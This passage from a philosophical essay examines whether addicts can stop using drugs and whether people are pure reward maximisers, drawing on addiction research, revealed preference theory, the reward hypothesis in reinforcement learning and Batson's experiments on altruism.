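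Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, defend a milder view of compulsion, saying that theories of addiction never meant the word literally, as an inability to do otherwise. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat an action despite a conscious desire not to, but in addiction research "compulsive" usually means that someone keeps taking a drug despite the harm it does, whether or not they want to stop. The word therefore covers both people who can't carry out a decision to stop and people who don't respond to strong reasons to stop.

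Heilig and colleagues argue that addiction makes bad choices, some of them fatal, more likely without removing the ability to make good ones. Most addicts still choose well much of the time. In Irene's example, lowering her daily chance of success from 99.9 to 98 per cent would look trivial on any one day, but over a year it would turn probable success into almost certain relapse.

In his book *Addiction*, the psychologist Gene Heyman calls addiction a disorder of choice and rejects the idea that heavy drug use is beyond the user's control. Heyman (2017) reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after four to six years. He relies on surveys of the general population, which include people who never went to a clinic. Many of those who quit had little or no help.

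Heilig and colleagues reply that some of these people may never have had a severe addiction. They cite a study that re-interviewed people five years after they had reported being dependent on alcohol at some point in their lives. All of them should have met the criteria for lifetime dependence again, since recovering doesn't change whether someone was ever dependent. About 90 per cent of the women and 95 per cent of the men from treatment units did, compared with only about 30 per cent of the women and 65 per cent of the men from the wider community. In a large American survey, close to 10 per cent of people with alcohol dependence, or over 1 per cent of the population, never recovered while the survey followed them. With opioids, fewer than 30 per cent of surviving users were stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years.

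Heyman's surveys are good evidence that most people who meet the usual criteria can stop, but weaker evidence about the most severe cases. Heilig and colleagues' figures don't prove that those who never stopped were unable to, since some may have had too little reason to stop. Levy (2013) argues in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)* that the brain changes typical of addiction impair people only in certain surroundings. If so, we can't tell whether a person is able to stop by looking only at their brain.

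Heyman also explains why free people might choose so badly. They compare today's options and overlook how today's choice affects later ones. Suppose a day with the button is always worth 2 units more than a day without it, but each day of pressing in the last ten lowers today's value by 0.6, whether or not the person presses today. Someone who hasn't pressed for ten days gets 8 units by abstaining or 10 by pressing. Someone who has pressed on all ten gets 2 or 4. Pressing is better on every day considered alone, yet someone who always presses gets 4 units a day and someone who never does gets 8. If the daily presser stopped, the first four days would be worse than usual, but by the eighth day their total would be higher than if they had kept pressing. Someone could follow this pattern even if they cared as much about next week as about today, as long as they never considered the days together.

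Holton and Berridge doubt that mistakes like this can fully explain addiction. People who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take up the drug than people who never used it, even though they know better than anyone the harm it does and no longer have to endure withdrawal to quit. If addiction were a matter of ignorance or of avoiding withdrawal, they should be the least likely to start again.

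Holton and Berridge's explanation is that drugs leave behind cravings that cues can set off years later. In an experiment by Cindy Wyvell, rats learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a noise signalled free sugar. She then injected amphetamine into some rats' dopamine systems and tested all the rats with no sugar available. The drugged rats pressed no more than the others until they heard the noise. Then they pressed over four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more than undrugged rats hearing the same noise. The extra pressing stopped when the noise did. In a related experiment, rats that had been off amphetamine for ten days still pressed twice as often at the noise as rats that had never had it. It is hard to see how the noise could have changed the rats' beliefs about sugar so briefly, so Holton and Berridge conclude that dopamine had directly amplified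 the rats' wanting.

*The Addict in Us All* (2014) argues that an addict's craving behaves more like an intention than an ordinary desire. If you want to visit St Petersburg and then hear that Moscow is better, your desire weakens. A craving doesn't weaken when the addict comes to believe that the drug is harmful or even unpleasant, and it leads to action unless something stops it. In people, self-control can stop it, but this takes effort and doesn't always work. The paper argues that these cravings differ from ordinary temptations in their strength and in how people acquire them, but not in their nature.

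This account fits Irene well. At noon, with the button in a drawer, her urge to press it is weak and her decision is easy to keep. When she hears the click of a switch like the one on her stimulator, the urge may rise sharply for a few minutes. She could usually be able to stop and still fail whenever a surge comes at a bad moment.

Holton and Berridge, like Ainslie, think that people who expect to give in have little reason to resist. They also report that airline pilots and anaesthetists who are caught using drugs, and must then pass frequent random tests to keep their jobs, are remarkably good at giving up. They can't tell themselves that one more dose won't matter, because a single failed test will end their career. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, also stress that addicts can respond to incentives. But pilots have unusually good jobs to lose,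 so their success shows what people can do with strong support and high stakes, and is weaker evidence of what an unemployed addict can do.

### Offers of money, sugar and food

The psychologist Carl Hart tested how drug users respond to much smaller incentives by recruiting regular crack users to stay in a hospital during an experiment. Each day they smoked a sample dose, then had several chances to choose between another dose of the same size and five dollars in cash or vouchers. They received the money only when they left, which could be weeks later. When the dose was large they usually took it, but when it was small they often chose the money. If they had been unable to refuse crack, or had cared only about the next few minutes, they should have taken even the small doses.

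In *The Impact of Disulfiram Treatment on the Reinforcing Effects of Cocaine*, 17 people who were dependent on cocaine and not seeking treatment faced a similar choice, between infusions and increasing sums of money. They chose the infusion over the money more often when it contained 20 milligrams of cocaine than when it contained only salt water. When they were also taking disulfiram, a medicine for alcohol dependence, they still chose between the two, but they took more infusions of both kinds. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* interprets the effect of dose in such studies as a sign that users are pursuing a goal, since a habit should not depend on what the drug is worth to them.

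Neither group was trying to quit, however. Turning down a dose for five dollars is good evidence that someone can refuse a drug for a reason, but it doesn't show that they could keep refusing for a year.

Animals often give up drugs for something sweet. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, the neuroscientist Serge Ahmed and his colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave them water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Of these rats, 94 per cent preferred saccharin. Another 24 rats had come to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing, but they quickly switched once it gave saccharin. According to Heilig and colleagues, later experiments found that rats would also give up heroin, methamphetamine and alcohol for a sweet alternative.

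*Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* notes that rats can shift this preference towards the drug if the dose or the work required changes, or if they have to wait for the sugar. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys that could get food only by choosing it over cocaine. For eight days they chose cocaine almost every time, and they lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight. In 1940 Spragg found that chimpanzees normally preferred a banana to morphine, but those dependent on morphine preferred the drug during withdrawal.

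An animal can seem indifferent to how much work a reward requires when it isn't. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* discusses a rat that could work for cocaine or for a break from a task in which it had to avoid punishment. When the experimenters changed the relative amount of work the two required by a factor of four, the rat worked harder for whichever now required more, and took almost the same amount of each as before. It may have valued them most in combination, as some people value coffee with a cigarette. If we had measured only how much cocaine it took, we might have mistaken the rat's persistence for compulsion.

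Experiments that pay people to abstain come closer to testing whether a decision can last. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues randomly assigned 40 people dependent on cocaine to counselling alone or to counselling with vouchers that they earned by passing urine tests. Over 24 weeks, the longest unbroken period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 without. Of those offered vouchers, 75 per cent completed treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The vouchers evidently helped people abstain for longer, but even with them the average longest period was less than half of the 24 weeks.

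### Pickard's many reasons

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has worked with addicted people in a therapeutic community, argues in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) that no single theory explains why people keep using drugs that harm them. Some struggle with cravings, and for some the cause may be a brain disorder. Others use drugs to cope with suffering, to hurt themselves or to die. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice* gives some support to the point about suffering. It concludes that addicted people mostly take drugs deliberately to relieve bad feelings, and less often out of habit or compulsion.

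In *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Pickard calls drug use in addiction voluntary, meaning that it is flexible and directed at a goal. Her main evidence is that people and animals tend to take a meaningful alternative when they have one. She describes a treatment in which patients signed a contract to quit, the rest of their group added messages of support, and they carried the paper with them all week. She says it helped many patients, though not all, and that a piece of paper could hardly have cured a brain disease. This is a clinician's recollection, not a trial, and it doesn't rule out a disease, since encouragement may help with many illnesses. But it does suggest that some patients could act on reasons other than payment.

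Pickard includes people's sense of who they are among the things that keep them using drugs. She quotes a man who said of cocaine, "I don't know who to be without it." In an informal study, the psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had quit that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, and all of the self-described smokers had started again. Those who called themselves ex-smokers may have been more determined or less dependent, so the difference doesn't prove that the label helped.

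If Pickard is right, a person may keep pressing the button for reasons that have little to do with reward. Someone who presses until it hurts because they think they deserve the pain is not seeking the most reward. The same is true of someone who finds the button dull but can't imagine being anything except the person with the button, unless they value that identity for how it makes them feel.

### Whether responding to payment shows freedom

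Someone could object that these experiments show only that people and animals are sensitive to reward. A rat that leaves cocaine for saccharin is taking what it prefers, and we don't credit it with free will. A crack user who takes five dollars instead of a dose may be just as compelled by the money.

This is right about motive. Crack users who choose money over a small dose may simply be maximising reward, like the mice that stopped pressing when pressing brought shocks.

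But the payments are still evidence about ability, because the second standard requires only that a person can stop for some reason, and money is one. Many philosophers would require more before calling the person free, such as the ability to weigh different kinds of reason and act on the result. A man who would put the button down for cash, but not for a promise, a medical warning or his daughter's birthday, has only a very narrow ability to stop.

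It also matters whether payment is just a stronger temptation than the drug or helps the person think about what they give up by using it. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* favours the second explanation, proposing that a concrete, immediate reward makes it easier to attend to life without the drug. It suggests that this may be why prize draws can do better than vouchers that cost more. If payment were only a stronger temptation, the cheaper scheme should do worse. However, people who enjoy gambling may value the chance of a prize at more than it costs, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

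### Ability and reward vary independently

Whether a person can stop is a separate question from whether stopping would bring them more reward, so there are four cases. In the table, everyone keeps pressing, and the numbers are units of reward per hour, counting all later effects.

| | Going on brings the most reward | Stopping would bring more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Able to stop | A contented user gets 10 from the button and could get at most 4 elsewhere. | A volunteer gets 3 from the button and could get 8 outdoors, but has promised to finish an experiment. |
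| Unable to stop | A willing addict gets 10 from the button and could get at most 4 elsewhere, and a craving would defeat any decision to stop. | An unwilling addict gets 3 from the button and could get 8 with his family, but a craving defeats every decision to stop. |

The unwilling addict loses 5 units of reward an hour by continuing, so a person can be compelled without maximising reward. The contented user can stop at any time but has no reward-based reason to, so being free to stop doesn't show that someone isn't maximising reward. The volunteer freely gives up reward by pressing to keep a promise, even after counting any guilt about leaving. The person in Heyman's account who never looks beyond today also freely gives up reward, but by mistake.

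The willing addict and the contented user behave identically as long as nothing changes. If a new alternative worth 15 units becomes available, a contented user who wants reward switches to it, while the willing addict keeps pressing for 10. A pure reward maximiser has to choose the best option in every situation it might meet, so the willing addict was never one in the full sense, even while his craving happened to agree with his interests.

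If the willing addict tries to leave for the 15 units but the craving stops him, he may still want only reward and be unable to get the most of it, like a prisoner in a locked cell. But if he knows about the 15 units and doesn't even try to leave, he must want something else more, perhaps the drug itself.

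## What would show that a person is not a pure reward maximiser

A determined reward theorist could still object that if the addict stays when he knows about a better offer, staying must be more rewarding to him than it appears from the numbers. They could say the same about Paul's visit to his friend, or about anyone who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage. Philosophers have long criticised the use of such replies to defend psychological egoism, which Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) defines as the doctrine that people can ultimately pursue only their own self-interest. Queensborough Community College's *Teleological Theories* explains that whenever someone acts for another person's good, the egoist can say that they did it for the satisfaction. We can't use a theory that fits whatever people do to predict what they will do next.

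This charge is fair if "more rewarding" means only that the person chose it. Economists have worked out exactly how much such a claim implies.

### What consistent choices prove

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts two ways of thinking about choice. In the older one, preferences have their own content, such as a preference for whatever gives more pleasure, and choices follow from them. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of them. The economist Ian Little, whom Martins quotes via Amartya Sen, thought this an advantage because the theory explains consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behavior".

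Suppose Paul chooses a visit over the button, the button over a book, and a visit over a book. We can give the visit a 3, the button a 2 and the book a 1, and say that he maximises this number. The numbers 100, 7 and 6 would work just as well. But if he instead chose the book over the visit, his choices would form a cycle, and no numbers would fit them.

Lecture notes from Columbia University state the general result for a finite set of options. Choices fit a utility function, which gives each option a number, if and only if they meet two consistency conditions. One is that a chosen option is still chosen when other options are removed from the menu. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey a similar theorem about shoppers, which Afriat proved in 1967. A shopper's purchases are consistent with maximising a continuous and increasing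 utility function if and only if the preferences they reveal contain no cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

These theorems show that a consistent chooser can be described as maximising something, but they don't show what the chooser wants. Paul's 3, 2 and 1 could measure how much he expects to enjoy each option, how much good it does his friend, or how much his mother would approve. Someone who always chose the most painful option would have a utility function too, with the worst pain ranked highest. *Rational fools* reports that Sen used the term "definitional egoism" for an approach that calls people self-seeking when it assumes only that they are consistent. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects to using one ordering for a person's interests, welfare, ideals and actual choices, and writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must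 be a bit of a fool".

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so we also have to know how good they are at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's mistakes and biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If Paul leaves the button to join his friend, he may be good at getting what he wants, and want his friend to have company. He may instead want only stimulation, but be so bad at pursuing it that he always does the opposite. Or he may want nothing and behave this way anyway.

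Watching Paul for longer would not help, because all three descriptions can fit everything he would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't help either, since some absurd descriptions are among the simplest. They conclude that we need assumptions about people that we can't get from their behaviour alone. Any test of Paul's motives therefore has to assume that he broadly understands his options and doesn't systematically choose the opposite of what he wants.

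### Goals that no reward captures

We might still look for behaviour that no reward could explain. Computer scientists have done so because of the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis is trivially true for any one fixed way of behaving because, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, we can define a reward of +1 for every act that fits the behaviour and −1 for every act that doesn't.

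*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, the act and what the act leads to. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to act differently in two situations, but either act can go with either situation. Suppose Nora wants to press her button exactly once a day, in the morning or in the evening. Let pressing and resting be worth a and b in the morning, and c and d in the evening.

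Her good days are worth a + d and b + c.

Her bad days are worth a + c and b + d.

The two good days together are worth a + b + c + d, and so are the two bad days, so no choice of numbers can make both good days worth more than both bad ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general reason. If two policies are both the best possible under such a reward, any mixture of their actions must be equally good. When Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small artificial environments, nearly every setting they tried had some tasks that no Markov reward could capture.

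But the difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on what Nora did in the morning, because we can then give her 1 unit for doing the opposite in the evening. Her goal shows that her reward would have to take account of the past, not that she wants something besides reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for reward to capture them. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty:

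1. The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
2. Their preferences never go round in a circle.
3. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. If they rank a banana between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana.

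When these hold, every possible history of experience has a utility, u, and we can define the reward for each new moment as the utility it adds:

r = u(history including the new moment) − u(history so far)

The rewards then add up to the utility by construction, as the daily changes in a bank account add up to its balance. Bowling and colleagues say the hypothesis holds trivially in this case. However, working out each reward may require a complete memory of the past.

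A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Putting the same experience before two possible futures may reduce the difference in value between them, but it must not reverse which is better. Nora's preferences break this condition because she would rather rest in the evening if she pressed in the morning, and would rather press if she did not.

Breaking one of the first four conditions is more serious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis does not allow for goals that can't be compared. Paul might be unable to rank loyalty to his friend against a week of bliss. If he were merely indifferent, an extra hour of bliss should make him prefer the bliss. If it doesn't, he has no complete ranking for a reward to match.

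Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal with a constraint can violate the third condition. Suppose Paul wants as much pleasure as possible, provided his friend has at least a 50 per cent chance of company.

| Plan | Friend's chance of company | Paul's pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 |
| B | 20% | 10 |
| Coin toss between A and a full day's visit | 80% | 3 |
| Coin toss between B and a full day's visit | 60% | 6 |

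A full day's visit guarantees company and gives Paul 2 units of pleasure. He prefers A to B because B breaks his rule. But both coin tosses satisfy the rule, so he prefers the one with B. Given both preferences, Paul can't be maximising the expected value of any reward, even one that depends on his whole history.

This is the kind of behaviour we were looking for, but it is weak evidence about motive. People also violate these conditions through ordinary errors of judgement, even when only their own gain is at stake. Meeting all five conditions wouldn't make Paul a hedonist either, since a man who wanted only his friend's recovery could meet them too. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that reward numbers in this theory have no meaning apart from the preferences they represent. We therefore can't use them to determine whether Paul wants pleasure, company for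 his friend or anything else.

### Measuring reward without looking at choices

The reward account therefore needs a measure of reward that doesn't depend on choices, such as a brain signal or reported pleasure. If Paul left the button knowing that staying would give him more reward by that measure, including later effects, he would not be maximising reward in that sense.

Brain signals are hard to measure in people. Functional MRI detects slow changes in blood oxygen, and each reading covers a great many cells. PET scans can show dopamine release, but only over many minutes. Researchers have measured rapid changes in dopamine at very few sites, in a few patients having brain surgery.

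There may also be no single reward signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of a reward, and that several separate pathways carry information from the body to the dopamine system. Researchers therefore have to decide how to combine the signals. If they pick the combination that best predicts people's choices, Paul's visit may score highest just because he chose it, and the claim that he maximises reward becomes empty again.

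Asking people how much pleasure they feel is easier, and it may be good enough when one person is comparing experiences that differ a lot. Suppose Paul's ratings average 8 for the button and 6 for visits, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, one rating of each would put them in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 ratings of each would reduce this to about once in 400 times.

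But averaging can't remove a consistent bias. Paul may rate his visits highly because he thinks a good friend should enjoy them. People may also misremember how an experience felt, so he should rate it while it is happening. A scale that ends at 10 can't show how much better one experience is than another if both deserve more than 10. Nobody knows whether Paul's 8 is more or less pleasant than Nora's, but the tests can avoid this problem by comparing Paul's ratings only with each other.

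### Batson's method

A reward theorist can still point to some pleasure that the ratings missed. Batson has faced this objection for decades in his work on helping. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) sets out his hypothesis that feeling compassion for someone in need produces a desire for that person's welfare as an ultimate goal. The difficulty is that helpers usually gain something too, such as relief from their own distress, freedom from guilt or a pleasant glow.

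In-Mind's *Altruism* compares this to having one equation with two unknowns. The solution is to change the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach one of the possible goals. If people still help just as much, researchers can rule out that goal.

Batson's easy-escape experiments tested whether people help others only to relieve their own distress. Highly empathic people tended to help even when they could easily leave. In-Mind reports that people who felt little empathy helped less when leaving was easy, which shows that leaving gave people another way to get relief.

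Empathic people might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, people had a chance to help a young woman in need, and some expected to hear whether she had improved while others expected no news. If joy were the goal, highly empathic people should have helped less when they expected no news. In the other two, people learned how likely it was that the person had improved and could then choose to hear an update. Those seeking joy should have wanted the update most when good news was most likely. None of the experiments produced the pattern that the joy explanation predicts.

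Batson and Shaw (1991) reviewed this research in *Evidence for Altruism* and argued that people help from several kinds of motive, including altruistic ones. May (2011) reports that several critics think some egoistic explanations are still possible. But because of this method, egoists have had to specify which reward people are seeking, and some of their answers have turned out to be wrong.

### Four tests for a person with a button

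The same method could be used on Paul. Suppose his friend is in a distant hospital, and a volunteer will sit with his friend, who would otherwise be alone, if Paul puts the button down for an hour. Pressing gives Paul 10 units of reward a minute and stopping gives him 4, so he gets 360 fewer units if he stops for the hour. Each test removes a reward that he might be stopping for, or makes it clearer that he gives up reward by stopping.

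| Test | Paul seeks only reward | Paul wants his friend to have company for its own sake | Paul acts on desires trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will never learn whether the volunteer came | Goes on | Stops if he wants it enough | Stops at first, but perhaps less often as stopping goes unrewarded |
| He will forget having made the choice | Goes on | Stops if he wants it enough | Stops if his concern is stronger than the button's pull |
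| The button exceeds every measured alternative | Goes on | Stops if he wants it enough | More likely to stop if he has seldom pressed |
| A pill would remove all regret at going on | Takes the pill and goes on | May refuse it, or take it and stop anyway | May refuse it if he has learned to dislike being callous |

We would learn little if Paul kept stimulating himself, since he might care about his friend but not enough to give up 360 units, or he might be unable to stop. Stopping would be more informative, once we had dealt with the reward theorist's replies.

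If Paul never learns whether the volunteer came, he can't be stopping for good news or his friend's thanks. The reward theorist's best reply is that he enjoys the thought of his friend having company, which he can do without any news. To separate the thought from the fact, suppose Paul has put the button down and can either have the volunteer sent but come to believe that nobody went, or have nobody sent but come to believe that his friend had company. He should choose the first if he wants his friend to have company, and the second if he wants the pleasant belief. Nobody can yet change beliefs so precisely, so for now we can only ask people to imagine the choice, as in the surveys about the experience machine.

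Paul might still enjoy the moment of deciding to help, but erasing his memory limits how long that enjoyment can last. Suppose that one minute after choosing, he will forget he had a choice. To make up for the 360 units, his satisfaction and any guilt he avoids in that minute would together have to be worth 36 times what the button gives him in a minute. If the reward theorist insists that they are, the experimenter could vary the time before Paul forgets. If he stops for the satisfaction, he should be less willing to stop when it will last ten seconds than when it will last a day. If he stops for his friend, the delay should make little difference.

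Some sedatives already leave patients awake but unable to later remember what happened. They also affect judgement, so a choice made under sedation might not show what the person normally wants. On Carruthers's theory, the pleasure Paul takes in imagining his friend with company could determine his choice no matter how soon he forgets it, but then he would not be maximising expected reward.

In the test where the button must be more rewarding than every alternative, simply turning up the current may not work, because too much can be unpleasant. The experimenter would need to find the setting that Paul himself rates highest. By the usual stopping rule, a maximiser leaves only when something else offers more, so Paul should have no reward-based reason to leave. The reward theorist may reply that guilt makes the button less rewarding for him in a way the ratings miss. To include any guilt, his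 ratings should therefore come from days when he actually kept pressing and left his friend alone, and from the following week. He also has to know and believe the results, since someone who wrongly expects to feel terrible might stop for the sake of reward.

Alternatively, Paul may stop out of habit. Years of rewarding friendship may have trained him to drop whatever he is doing when a friend needs him. In that case, he doesn't always maximise reward, but reward could still be the only thing he wants for its own sake. Psychologists can distinguish habits from goals by changing what an act achieves. In an example from Abel and Ho, an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence that it was going there for the water and not from habit.

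The experimenter could tell Paul that his friend's sister is already at the bedside, so the volunteer is no longer needed. If Paul goes back to the button, he was probably stopping to get his friend company. If he still stops, he may be acting from habit or want something else, such as a rest. This test would not show whether he wanted his friend to have company for the friend's sake or for his own pleasure, so it has to be combined with the other controls.

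Even a pure reward maximiser would stop pressing the button if guilt spoiled the pleasure enough. But if a maximiser were offered a pill that removed all regret about continuing, he should take it and keep pressing. If Paul refuses the pill, that suggests he isn't simply trying to avoid guilt. If he takes it and still stops, that is better evidence, because the pill has removed his guilt but not his wish for his friend to have company.

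Paul might refuse the pill only because he distrusts strange pills. To check this, the experimenter could offer him an equally strange pill that removes a useless regret, such as one about a bad speech he gave at a wedding. If he accepts that pill but refuses the first, distrust is unlikely to be the reason.

The reward theorist could also say that Paul refuses the pill because the thought of becoming callous is unpleasant. Suppose instead that he has already taken the pill by mistake and can choose whether to take an antidote. He feels no regret about pressing, and the thought of pressing without regret doesn't trouble him. A pure reward maximiser would not take the antidote, because it would bring back the guilt. If Paul takes it so that he will go on caring properly about his friend, he is choosing to feel worse. He may have learned to value being that kind of person because it was rewarding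 in the past, but he would not be seeking reward now.

If each test removes only one reward, Paul might still stop for a different reward each time, such as a pleasant thought in one test and avoiding guilt in another. Batson's helpers could likewise have wanted relief in one experiment and joy in the next. Suppose the reward theorist's explanation of each of the four tests has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the explanations were independent, the chance that all four were right would be less than 1 per cent. But if they all depended on the same hidden pleasure, it could still be 30 per cent.

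The best test would therefore remove all these rewards at once. Paul would take the pill, receive no news, soon forget his choice, and have the button at the setting he likes best. Suppose he still stopped, but went back to pressing when he heard that his friend already had company. A reward theorist would then have to propose a reward that didn't show up in Paul's ratings and didn't depend on guilt, later memories or news of his friend. If the only evidence for that reward was that he had stopped, calling it a reward would explain no more than calling his choice a preference.
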